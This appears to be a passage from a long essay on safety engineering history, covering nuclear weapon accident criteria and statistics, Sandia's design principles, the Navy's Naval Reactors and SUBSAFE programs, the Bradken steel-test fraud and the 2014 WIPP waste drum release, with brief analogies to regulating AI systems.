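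In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs collided with a tanker plane near Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation, and took until April to recover another bomb from the sea. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs crashed and burned near the US base at Thule, Greenland, contaminating the ice. The next day, the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

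That decision may have improved safety more than any device did. The US government acknowledges 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons. Thirty-one happened between 1950 and 1968, and the other was a missile explosion in Arkansas in 1980. The shift from bombers to missiles probably explains some of the drop. But fewer flights also meant fewer crashes, which was clear without an estimate of how likely a bomb was to explode in one.

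### The criteria of 1968

By the late 1960s, officials were quoting probabilities that did not mean the same thing. Weaver describes confusion about whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, and to a year or a weapon's whole life. If each weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding by accident each year, the chance that at least one in a stockpile of 10,000 will do so is about one in 100 a year. Some agencies also included the low chance of an accident happening, while others assumed that it already had.

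Carl Walske, a senior Defense Department official for atomic energy, settled the matter in the spring of 1968, soon after Thule. His letters appear in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel of three physicists chaired by Sidney Drell. They set these limits:

| Situation | Highest permitted chance |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in a billion of a nuclear explosion, per weapon lifetime |
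| Accidents and other abnormal conditions | 1 in a million of a nuclear explosion, each time a weapon is exposed |
| The conventional explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in a million of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT |

The first two limits apply until the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for use. The third exists because a crash is likely to set off the conventional explosive at a single point, whereas an intended nuclear explosion requires a more precise detonation.

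Walske's wording removed much of the ambiguity. The limit for accidents assumes that the accident has happened, so nobody can meet it by arguing that crashes are rare. But the wording does not cover the scattering of plutonium, which was the harm at Palomares and Thule, where no nuclear explosion occurred. The government still had no numerical limit for that harm when the Drell panel reported in 1990.

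### What 32 accidents can show

None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion. Suppose that each had the same chance p of causing one, independently of the others. The chance that n accidents would all pass without an explosion is then (1 − p)^n. To find how large p could plausibly be, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a clean record would have been only 5 percent likely:

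(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the risk. For 32 accidents, the approximation gives 9.4 percent and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/32), gives 8.9 percent. The record therefore supports a claim that the risk is below about 9 percent per accident, roughly 90,000 times the permitted limit. Supporting a claim of one in a million in the same way would require about 3 million accidents without an explosion, which would take nearly two million years at the US accident rate of 1950 to 1968.

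The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. If the chance of a nuclear explosion in each accident had been one in a million, 32 accidents would almost certainly have passed without one, but even at 2 percent this would have happened about half the time. In 1990 *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, written for Congress by Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, described the weapons' nuclear safety record as "perfect". That was correct, but 32 accidents are too few to show which of those two risks the weapons carried.

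The 9 percent bound is probably too low. Some of the early accidents involved bombs without their nuclear material installed, which could not have produced a nuclear explosion. If only 16 of the 32 accidents could have produced one, the bound rises to 17 percent. The four bombs exposed at Palomares and the four at Thule do not add to the count, because bombs in the same crash are not independent trials. Designs have also changed, so the survival of a bomb from 1961 is weak evidence that one built in 1985 would survive.

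A government that set a limit of one in a million on catastrophic behavior by an AI system would also need millions of trials to confirm by testing alone that the system met it. Running that many trials would be much cheaper than with weapons, but the results would be good evidence only if the system behaved in the trials as it does in real use.

### Principles that engineers can inspect

Sandia set up a weapon safety department in 1968. Its engineers concluded that they could not work out the odds from past accidents, so they studied how weapon parts behave when burned or crushed. Circuit boards that were supposed to keep electricity away from critical places melted and carried it there instead. Wires from opposite sides of a weapon could touch. The engineers collected the damaged hardware in what they called the burned board room and showed it to managers and visiting officials.

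By 1972 they had a new design approach, called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. Weaver describes four principles behind it. Isolation means barriers keep stray energy away from the parts that could set off the weapon. Incompatibility means those barriers open only for a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. Inoperability means that, in a severe fire or crash, some part the weapon needs to explode will fail permanently before the barriers do. Independence means the safeguards do not all fail for the same reason.

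An engineer can check a design against these principles without knowing how often weapons catch fire. Inoperability depends mainly on which part fails first as the temperature rises, and engineers can test that in a furnace. The result should hold for many different fires, including some nobody has thought of.

Independence connects the principles to Walske's numbers. If each of two safeguards fails in one accident out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one out of a million. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a failure rate of one in 1,000, which is expensive but possible. The multiplication is valid only if the second safeguard still holds 999 times out of 1,000 in accidents that have defeated the first. If it fails in one of every 100 such accidents, the combined risk is one in 100,000, ten times the limit. Weaver warns that independence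 becomes harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex, which was also Perrow's objection to backup devices.

### What the argument from design has to supply

A House Armed Services Committee panel thought it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively" that weapons met limits like one in a million in all circumstances. Where counting falls short, engineers have to argue from the weapon's design. They must list the ways an accident could set off the weapon, measure how the parts behave in each case, and show that the safeguards fail for different reasons. They must also check that stored weapons still match the design. The list is the weakest part because, although engineers can test whether a barrier survives a fire, they can't test whether they have thought of every kind of accident.

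The calculations can also be wrong. Until the late 1980s, designers modeled accidental detonations in two dimensions because computers were too slow for three. Three-dimensional models, run on faster machines, later showed that the older ones had been inadequate and sometimes misleading. For some warheads already in service, the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater than the laboratories had believed.

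To find such errors sooner, the panel recommended "red teams" that would look for dangers in each weapon and include nobody from its design team. In a dispute, it wanted those who claimed that a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof, and it considered a lack of data a reason to take the matter to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA had instead put the burden on those who claimed that launching was unsafe.

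Weaver is more confident than the panel was, writing that a properly built weapon of the newer kind meets Walske's limits "regardless of the accident type encountered". The panel's caution seems better justified, because Weaver also points out that most engineers in the 1950s and 1960s believed their own designs were safe.

### The long refit

Sandia's engineers had a solution by 1972, four years after Walske set the limits, but only 52 percent of US nuclear weapons had it at the beginning of 1990.

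Bob Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973 and required the new safety features in every new design. The first weapons with these features entered the stockpile in 1977. Older weapons were harder to change because they were already in military hands and somebody would have to pay for the work. In 1974 Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then built the weapons, to recommend refitting or retiring seven types carried by aircraft. William Stevens, who led Sandia's weapon safety department, recalled the response from Washington as "mostly delaying actions". When his colleagues showed officials the burned circuit boards, some were furious and took the briefing as an attack on how they managed the stockpile. Some of Sandia's own senior managers opposed a refit because it would suggest that the laboratory had made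 mistakes.

Officials found it easier to delay because no one could measure the risk. A review in the mid-1970s could not predict how likely the older weapons were to explode in certain accidents, or even show how unsafe any of them was. Senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had ever exploded by accident, they could order more studies and wait for newer weapons to replace the old ones. Like Thiokol's engineers, Peurifoy and his colleagues had good reasons to think that the hardware would behave unpredictably, but they could not quantify the danger.

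Deadlines also worked against refits. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that Sandia treated the delivery dates for new weapons as absolute requirements. The dates came from a schedule based on a document the President approved every year, and Stevens knew of none that Sandia had missed. When a government review questioned the record, Peurifoy and a colleague documented that other agencies had caused every delay. Refits had no comparable schedule, and the program that paid for them gave priority to producing new weapons, so refits came after work that had a fixed date.

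The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, and refits began in 1984. A task group appointed by the President called the delay "distressing" because the technical means had existed since 1973.

The slowest response concerned a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert at their bases. Engineers had raised concerns about its warhead since 1974. In 1980 a bomber loaded with these missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. In 1988 a panel led by Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, warned the Energy Department that "attention to safety has waned", but the missiles stayed on the bombers until a senator and the press took up the issue. Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn during a visit to Sandia, and Glenn went to the Secretary of Energy. The laboratory directors testified to Congress, and the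 Washington Post published the story. In June 1990, sixteen years after engineers first raised concerns, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off the alert bombers. He later banned loading them in peacetime.

The officials who waited had a case, since no weapon exploded and many of the older types were due for replacement anyway. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 assessment by the advocacy organization Los Alamos Study Group, concludes that retiring weapons had resolved most of the Drell panel's concerns. It also argues that upgrades to weapon safety buy far less safety per dollar than other federal spending. That comparison is less convincing because it depends on the probability of an accidental explosion, which can't be estimated from the record. Cost also doesn't explain why officials left the missiles on alert bombers, since unloading them cost almost nothing.

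Peurifoy did not support every program justified by safety. A tribute published by Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) quotes his later response to claims that the country needed new and modernized warheads to improve safety, security and reliability: "I challenge each of these claims." People can use safety as an argument for a new weapon or dismiss the danger of an old one they want to keep.

### Who judged the weapons

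The Drell panel praised the military's care in handling weapons and traced many of the delays to how the government organized its reviews. The military service that would use a weapon always chaired the two main groups that examined its safety. Most members usually reported to that service, so raising an objection could hurt their careers. A one-star admiral chaired another safety committee, although some of its members were two-star officers. The Energy Department's top position for nuclear weapons had been vacant, or filled only by acting officials, for more than three years. The panel proposed an advisory committee that would report directly to the two Secretaries, and wanted the red teams to be able to take disagreements they could not settle with the designers directly to senior officials.

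Defense Department policy also called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". For example, in 1983 the government had to choose the conventional explosive for one of the warheads of the Trident II, a Navy submarine missile. One type was much less likely to go off in an accident but gave only about two-thirds as much energy for its weight. Using it would have meant carrying seven warheads on each missile instead of eight, giving up perhaps 10 percent of the range, or accepting somewhat smaller nuclear explosions. Officials chose the more sensitive explosive. They wanted the full range with eight warheads, and their experts thought the safety gain was minor because the Navy handled the missiles in isolated places.

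By 1990 the Cold War was ending and confidence in the safety calculations had fallen, so the panel asked for a new review but did not recommend a particular choice. Seven years after the decision, with the warhead already in production, some of the data needed for a credible safety analysis still did not exist.

### The Polaris warhead

A weapon can also fail by not working when ordered. This is easier to count, because engineers can take a sample of weapons out of service and check how many would have worked. Livermore found a serious fault this way in the W47, the warhead of the Navy's first submarine missile, Polaris.

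When the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1958, Livermore had not yet made the W47 warhead safe against a detonation of its conventional explosive at a single point. Without tests, its designers could not develop a warhead that was safe in itself, so they added a mechanical device to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. Corrosion later kept the device from moving fully out of the way when a warhead was armed. According to Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, samples indicated that "a large fraction" of the warheads would be duds, and that the number was rising with age. The laboratory solved the problem only after testing resumed, by replacing the part of the warhead that needed the device.

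Miller and colleagues blame the pause in testing rather than haste. Similar devices had worked in other weapons, and the designers were confident in this one. All three authors worked at Livermore, and their report argued against further limits on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to prefer this explanation. The schedule probably contributed too. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960, during the pause, so the Navy did not wait for a design that did not need the device.

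Full nuclear tests were also too few to establish reliability statistically. Livermore and Los Alamos usually exploded fewer than ten examples of a design over its life. Even after ten successes in a row, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of failure is 26 percent. The laboratories had to rely on tests of separate parts, calculations and the judgment of experienced designers, and they were sometimes wrong. One cruise missile warhead passed its non-nuclear tests in the cold, but in a nuclear test just before deployment its first stage produced only a small fraction of the expected yield. A third of the designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 needed further nuclear tests to find or fix problems, and in every case experts had thought the weapon was adequately tested.

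### The stockpile without nuclear tests

Miller and colleagues predicted that designers' judgment might begin to decay within three to five years if testing stopped. The United States stopped testing in 1992. The directors of the three weapons laboratories must now assess the stockpile every year, and Peurifoy later pointed out that the stockpile had passed 16 annual certifications. This counts only weakly against the prediction, because the people making the assessments are the ones whose judgment is in question, and no full test has checked their conclusions.

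Outside experts have not been very worried about accidents. At a 2012 workshop organized by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists, most participants thought that US warheads were reasonably safe. They were more concerned about cost, security, and command and control.

The weapons keep changing as parts wear out. In 2026 Sandia National Laboratories reported delivering more than 18,000 components for seven weapon systems in the stockpile and five modernization programs. Miller and colleagues had warned that old parts cannot be copied exactly, because suppliers close and materials vary from batch to batch. Engineers therefore have to show, for each replacement, that the weapon still meets limits that nobody can measure directly.

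### Sagan's test of the two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of US nuclear weapons to test normal accident theory against high reliability theory. He searched the records of the Cuban missile crisis, bomber accidents and false warnings of attack, and found many more close calls than the weapons' reputation for safety suggested. The weapons had looked like a good case for high reliability theory because the military had plenty of money and strict discipline, and no accident had caused a nuclear explosion.

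Some of the safeguards had created dangers. The bomber that crashed near Thule was there to monitor a radar station that would warn of a Soviet missile attack. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. But a crash that set off one of the bombs could have destroyed the station and looked like the start of a war. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better, and Perrow wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity".

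La Porte, a founder of the Berkeley group, replied to Sagan that its members had studied how certain organizations work and had never claimed that good management could eliminate accidents. Leveson and colleagues think the two schools have talked past each other, partly because neither properly distinguishes safety from reliability. Nuclear weapons show why the distinction matters. A Polaris warhead with a jammed safety device was unreliable, but the jam did not make it dangerous to its crew. At Goldsboro, a falling bomb was dangerous because the parts that prepare it to explode worked reliably.

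The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion can't settle the dispute. Perrow predicts that such systems will sometimes fail but doesn't say how often, and 32 accidents are too few to rule out even a fairly high risk. Close calls are ambiguous too. Goldsboro can be read as evidence that safeguards fail together or that one of them will hold.

The organizations' responses to warnings are more informative. High reliability theory predicts that they will be preoccupied with failure and quick to act on it. The Air Force did end its airborne patrols within a day of the Thule crash, and the Drell panel called the rapid repair of a fault in nuclear artillery shells exemplary. But a suspect missile stayed on alert bombers for 16 years, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. This delay is not good evidence for Perrow's theory either, since that theory concerns failures that happen despite everyone's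 best efforts. Here, engineers had identified the hazard and designed a remedy, and the officials responsible chose to wait.

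## Safety decisions kept apart from the schedule: nuclear submarines

The US Navy protects its submarines from reactor accidents and flooding through two differently designed organizations. Naval Reactors, which Hyman Rickover led from 1948, controls everything about the nuclear power plant, including its safety and its delivery. SUBSAFE, which the Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, deals with flooding. It divides authority among three offices, so the manager who has to deliver a submarine can't decide alone that it is fit to dive. The board that investigated the Columbia accident presented both organizations as examples for NASA.

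### Rickover's organization

Rickover ran Naval Reactors for 34 years. The day after he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order that made the organization permanent, according to *History of Naval Reactors*. Its director is now a four-star admiral with an eight-year term, the longest in the US military (NASA, 2003). A manager who expects to move on in two years can leave a doubtful part for a successor, but a director with an eight-year term is more likely to be there when it fails. Directors can still leave early, as John Richardson did in 2015, after less than three years, to become the Navy's senior officer.

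Rickover interviewed the people he hired, and his successors have kept up the practice. The current director told senators that he interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). At the time of NASA's study, the program's headquarters had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers. New engineers committed to five years and spent six months at the program's own reactor school. Even the head of public communications had technical training. At NASA, by contrast, the warning about Columbia's foam lost urgency as it passed through managers who asked no technical questions.

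Two laboratories, owned by the government and run by companies, do much of the design work. They do no other work, and in 2003 their contracts paid costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing early. One laboratory leads each new design and the other reviews it. When a laboratory makes a recommendation, it must write down its own view, and any dissent among its staff, without first asking headquarters to agree. (Thiokol's managers reversed their advice on Challenger after hearing that their customer was appalled by it.) A headquarters engineer then drafts a reply and sends it to the sections whose work it affects, with a pink copy for the admiral. If the engineers can't settle a disagreement, those who object write a dissent and the admiral decides.

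The heads of field offices and the laboratories' general managers also report problems directly to the admiral in letters every two weeks, and the captains of nuclear-powered ships write at least every quarter. In 1991 congressional auditors read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports from the program's land-based reactors. Most described minor events such as blown fuses and loose wires, which suggests that staff were used to reporting problems well before anyone was in danger.

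Rickover had a deadline too. In September 1954, when the first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, was nearly ready, a small steam pipe burst during a test at the dock. The shipyard had installed welded pipe where the design called for seamless pipe, and it could not tell from its records where else it had done so. Rickover made the shipyard tear out and replace all the suspect pipe. The Nautilus went to sea in January 1955.

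Inside Naval Reactors, the same people are responsible for safety and delivery. The safety section has no special veto, and there is no separate quality office. Safety decisions are kept apart from the schedule because the managers responsible for a submarine's schedule work elsewhere in the Navy and can't overrule the admiral who directs Naval Reactors on questions about the reactor. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* describes the program's legal responsibility as total, from research to the disposal of old plants. The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends heavily on the director, and few people could object if the director put the schedule ahead of the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee review new reactor designs, but NASA found no other outside review of reactor safety.

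### A record without a reactor accident

By 2003 Naval Reactors had run its reactors for a combined 5,400 years and reported no reactor accident. Its ships have now traveled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026), but reactor-years are a better measure of risk because a reactor can also fail in port. By the 3/n rule, 5,400 reactor-years without an accident support a claim that the risk is below about one in 1,800 per reactor each year. A risk at that limit would still mean an accident every 17 or 18 years, on average, among the 103 reactors the program had in 2003.

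The Soviet navy, which also built nuclear submarines in a hurry, is a more informative comparison. It had fatal reactor accidents on the K-19 in 1961, the K-27 in 1968 and the K-431 in 1985. The two navies differed in money and reactor design as well as in management, so Rickover's methods can't fully explain the American record, but clearly not every navy would have achieved it.

Part of the explanation is that the designers had made naval reactors less tightly coupled, in Perrow's terms. NASA's team noted that these reactors have large safety margins and usually fail slowly, so operators have time to respond, whereas a fault in a Shuttle or elsewhere in a submarine can quickly lead to disaster.

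### What sank the Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best guess at what happened. A pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room. Spray shorted out electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to rise by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

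The Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to the pressure of the sea. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, a new technique, on the condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of all the joints would have been substandard, but the submarine went back to sea with most of its joints untested. Rickover had faced the same kind of uncertainty about the Nautilus's pipes and had accepted a delay.

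Nobody knows exactly why the Thresher sank. Bruce Rule, who analyzed the Navy's underwater recordings, later argued that an electrical failure came first and that the hull did not flood until it collapsed. Whether flooding or an electrical failure came first, the reactor shut down when the crew most needed propulsion. Naval Reactors can correctly say that the Thresher had no reactor accident, but a shutdown that protects a reactor can still endanger the ship.

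### What SUBSAFE certifies

SUBSAFE is meant to keep the sea out and to get a submarine back to the surface if water comes in. The second aim would matter even if Rule is right about the Thresher. The program covers every structure, system and component critical to either aim, such as the pressure hull, the seawater pipes and the system that blows the ballast tanks. Other programs cover fire, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE does not "spread or dilute its focus", and that it is not meant to ensure that a submarine completes its mission.

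The Navy must certify the design, material, fabrication and testing of everything inside the boundary. It accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence, meaning statements of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. For a weld, the file might contain the record of the work, the inspection results and the welder's signature. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. If the evidence is missing, it refuses certification "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". An engineer's estimate that a failure is very unlikely would not meet this standard without supporting measurements or tests.

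Certification can also lapse. If a mechanic opens a certified pipe, the people who authorize, carry out and check the work must all sign for it, and the crew or a shipyard must test the system again. Critical parts need inspections at fixed intervals, and if a submarine misses one, the Navy can forbid it to submerge.

### Who can stop a submarine

Three headquarters offices share the decision, as the Navy described them in 2003:

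| Office | What it decides | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Cost, schedule and the choice among acceptable designs | Cannot waive a SUBSAFE requirement |
| Technical authority | Technical requirements and exceptions to them | Does not manage the budget or delivery date |
| Safety office | Whether the work and records comply | Does not own the technical requirements |

The program manager presents the evidence to a senior official for approval, with representatives of the other two offices present. Any of the three can stop the process until a problem is resolved. The official reviews the evidence before sea trials and again before the submarine can operate without restrictions. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) presents this separation of powers as central to the program's success.

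A program manager who wants an exception has to ask the technical authority, though shipyards can make some smaller decisions within written limits. For new submarines, NASA (2002) found that exceptions were rare and also needed the safety office's agreement. Submarines already in service receive exceptions more often, sometimes with a restriction such as a shallower maximum depth until they return to port for repairs. Shuttle managers could waive their own requirements, and NASA's team traced many of these waivers to requirements that engineers had known they could not meet. The Navy tries to write only requirements that its builders can meet, so a request for an exception still attracts attention.

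The safety office runs two kinds of audit. A functional audit examines how an organization works, and the Navy's own headquarters is audited this way along with its shipyards and contractors. A certification audit examines one submarine. Auditors check a broad sample of the work and trace the history of a few critical parts, including who installed a valve, whether that person had the right training, who watched the test and where the metal came from. Shipyards audit themselves first, so the safety office also checks whether they can find their own mistakes.

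The offices were less independent than they appear in the table. In 2002 the same admiral ran both the buying of new submarines and the directorate that contained the safety office, so he supervised the people who checked his own deliveries, although the technical authority belonged to a different directorate. By February 2003 the Navy had given the two jobs to different officers.

### Sixteen losses before, one after

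Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to noncombat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. No submarine with SUBSAFE certification has sunk at sea. The Scorpion was not certified, but the Navy believes the program would not have saved it.

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the program "wildly successful" and makes a similar comparison, but it wrongly attributes the earlier losses to the nuclear Navy. The Thresher was the first nuclear submarine the Navy lost, and most of the 16 were older boats that sank before the end of the Second World War. Between 1945 and the creation of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines: the Cochino after a battery explosion, the Stickleback after a collision, and the Thresher.

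Only the Thresher's loss was clearly of the kind that SUBSAFE addresses. If the chance of such a loss had been the same every year from 1945 to 2026, there would still have been about a 22 percent chance that a single loss fell in the first 18 of those 81 years, before SUBSAFE began. Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because the Navy started the program in response to a loss, so the period before it was bound to end with one.

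An accident in 2005 is better evidence of whether the submarines are sound. The San Francisco hit an undersea mountain in the Pacific at high speed, killing one sailor and injuring many others. The pressure hull held, and the crew brought the submarine to the surface. The accident severely tested both of SUBSAFE's aims, but one survival can't show how much was due to certification and how much to a strong design.

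### Twenty-two years to build

The Navy acted quickly after the Thresher sank, but it took much longer to complete the program:

| Time after the loss | What the Navy did |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Limited how deep all its submarines could dive |
| 2 months | Created SUBSAFE |
| 8 months | Issued the certification criteria |
| 11 years | Put the criteria, after 37 changes, into a single manual |
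| 22 years | Set up the independent safety and quality office |

The Navy had run audits since 1963, but SUBSAFE did not get the separate safety office that outsiders now admire until 1985, during a review of whether discipline had slipped. The new office's audits found discrepancies, several certified parts had failed or caused incidents, and the Challenger accident added urgency. A group of senior engineers concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals. This normalization of deviance occurred even though the program already had written evidence and regular audits. The Navy caught it before another submarine sank, partly because it was checking for lapses in discipline.

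The submarine command's headquarters staff must take training every year that includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, to keep the danger vivid. Naval Reactors teaches a seminar on Challenger, based partly on Vaughan's book, and more than 5,000 of its people had attended the seminar by 2003. In 2002 NASA's own team reported that the agency had not yet made Challenger part of its formal training.

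### The Bradken foundry

SUBSAFE depends on accurate records. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarine hulls. The steel had to pass strength and toughness tests, because a brittle hull could crack in a collision. In 2020 the US Justice Department announced that the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, had falsified results from 1985 to 2017 for at least 240 castings, about half of those the foundry made for the Navy. Bradken, which had owned the foundry since 2008, paid $10.9 million to settle the case. Thomas pleaded guilty and in 2022 was sentenced to 30 months in prison.

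Thomas suggested to investigators that she had passed some castings because she thought it was "stupid" of the Navy to require testing the steel at −100°F, which is far colder than any seawater. The requirement made more sense than she believed, because engineers test steel in extreme cold to find out how close it is to turning brittle. She could have asked the technical authority to change the requirement, and it would have had to answer her in writing. Instead she changed the numbers, so nobody else knew that those castings had not met the requirement.

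The fraud began in the year the Navy set up its safety office and lasted through 32 years of audits. In NASA's example of how auditors trace a part, one question is where to find the toughness tests for its batch of metal. An auditor who asked this about these castings would have found the paperwork complete. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard checked critical material when it arrived, but it used methods that did not damage the material, so it could not measure toughness, which requires breaking a sample. In 2017, a laboratory employee at the foundry noticed that test cards had been altered. Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but at first misled it by suggesting that they were not fraud.

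No submarine hull is known to have failed because of the castings, although the Navy had to pay for extra monitoring and maintenance. When Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that no certified submarine had ever sunk, Thomas had been inventing test results for 18 years. No one could have detected this from the loss record, because a hull with weak castings can survive for decades if nothing hits it. A program that depends on suppliers' tests should repeat some of them itself, on samples the supplier does not choose. An AI agency that accepted a company's own safety results would have the same weakness, but it could repeat many of the tests cheaply if it had access to the model.

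### A narrow job in a mature field

SUBSAFE's narrow scope helps people take its rules seriously, but it leaves out other ways to lose a submarine, such as fire. A fire on the Bonefish killed three sailors in 1988. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the Miami, and the Navy scrapped it rather than pay for repairs. Neither fire counts as a SUBSAFE failure. With a scope this narrow, someone also has to watch for hazards that no single program covers, such as a reactor shutdown that leaves a flooding submarine without power.

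The Navy also knows the technology it regulates well. It bases each new class of submarine on the specifications of earlier ones, so it can tell contractors what to achieve and how. When a technology is new and nobody yet knows the right method, the Navy reviews the contractor's proposed approach. This is a weaker check, but it might be the only one available in a young field.

As the only buyer, the Navy has unusual power over its suppliers. Two companies build its submarines, and one of them, Electric Boat, was building almost nothing else when NASA's team visited. The team described the Navy's leverage as "no certification, no submarine". A company with many other customers could refuse such terms, so a government would need a law to impose them.

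The Navy's pace is also slow. Design work on its new Columbia class of missile submarines began in 2010 and construction in 2021, and in a 2024 review the Navy estimated that the first one would arrive 12 to 16 months late. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors are good evidence that a state can hold to exact standards when the schedule slips, but weaker evidence that it can do so while meeting an urgent deadline, although Rickover did both with the Nautilus.

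### What a new program could copy in two years

The rules would be the quickest part to copy. An order or a law could bar the person responsible for the delivery date from waiving a safety requirement, and could give the director of a new agency an eight-year term. Contracts could pay a fixed fee with no reward for speed. Within weeks, the director could start requiring letters from laboratory heads and written dissents. The Navy took eight months to write its first certification criteria, and a new program could write its own in the same time if it chose the few failures most important to prevent and specified what evidence would show that each had been guarded against.

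Building the staff would take longer. In 1998 the command that oversees submarines was losing about 750 engineers a year. By 2002 it had hired 1,000 new ones, for a net gain of only 300, and experienced engineers still had to train them. Sullivan remained worried about having enough qualified people to support and check the work. A new agency would have to recruit without such experienced staff.

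NASA's team concluded in 2002 that a central technical authority might not be practical for NASA, and suggested an independent office to check compliance instead. Such an office might be easier for a new program to set up, but it can only check work against existing requirements. In a field where nobody yet knows the right requirements, it could approve work that meets the wrong ones. I would therefore put the first good engineers into the technical authority, even if that left the compliance office small for a while.

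The Navy's first measure, limiting how deep its submarines could dive, required the least knowledge. The Navy imposed the limit before it understood why the Thresher had sunk. An AI program could likewise restrict what a model is allowed to do, or who may use it, while its engineers work out what evidence would justify lifting the limits.

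## How gaps in expertise become technical errors

The metallurgist who falsified steel tests for the Navy broke a rule because she saw no point in it. People can also do damage while following an instruction if nobody has told them the reason for it. On February 14, 2014, a drum of nuclear waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a salt bed almost half a mile under New Mexico, and released plutonium and americium. It burst because it contained cat litter made from wheat instead of the clay that the laboratory's waste specialists had recommended.

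### From clay to wheat

Los Alamos stored large amounts of radioactive waste above ground, and in 2011 a wildfire came within a few miles of it. The Energy Department then agreed with the state of New Mexico to remove 3,706 cubic meters of the waste by June 30, 2014. Some of the drums held nitrate salts left over from purifying plutonium. Nitrates supply oxygen to a fire, which is why gunpowder contains one. The salts are fairly safe when mixed with enough clay or a mineral called zeolite, but plant material gives them a fuel to react with.

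The advice changed as it passed from the people who tested the salts to the people who packed them:

| Stage | Material to mix with the salts |
|---|---|
| Tests at an explosives center, 2010 | Zeolite or cement grout |
| Waste specialists' paper, May 2012 | Zeolite or clay cat litter, at least 1.5 parts to 1 part salt |
| Los Alamos procedure, August 2012 | An "organic" absorbent, at least 1.5 parts to 1 part waste |
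| What workers used | Cat litter made from wheat |

Nobody has established exactly how the wrong word got in. A common explanation is that someone heard or typed "an organic" instead of "inorganic". The phrase "cat litter" made the error harder to notice, because shops sell both organic and inorganic kinds. Whoever revised the procedure copied the ratio correctly, but using organic litter meant adding fuel to an oxidizer instead of diluting it. The workers followed the procedure. They also neutralized acidic liquid with a product that contained another organic chemical.

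### Reviewers who shared a blind spot

Several people could have caught the mistake. Los Alamos reviewed the revised procedure before approving it, but no one involved in the review recognized that the two materials were incompatible. Workers later saw some mixtures foam and smoke, and the Energy Department's investigators found that managers had not responded properly to the workers' concerns. The staff who certified drums for the repository relied on the laboratory's description of its own process. Their X-rays of the sealed drums could reveal liquid but could not show whether the litter was clay or wheat.

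A sentence in the procedure explaining that nitrates react with plant material might have helped, because the word "organic" would then have contradicted the text around it. Adding reviewers would not have helped if none of them knew the chemistry.

The deadline is only part of the explanation. The wrong word entered the procedure 22 months before the waste had to be gone, when there was still time to consult a chemist. Deadline pressure more plausibly explains what happened in 2013, when stopping to investigate the foam would have delayed the shipments. Los Alamos had also packed several hundred drums with similar ingredients, and only one is known to have burst, so managers who kept going saw little harm from it for more than a year.

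The Department of Energy split its investigation in two because nobody could safely enter the underground rooms at first, according to its *Operating Experience Summary* (2015). The first part, *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), examined how radioactive material reached the open air. The ventilation system had switched to filters after an alarm, but some air leaked past them. The second part, in 2015, traced the reaction to the packing at Los Alamos and concluded that proper procedures and a rigorous review would have prevented it.

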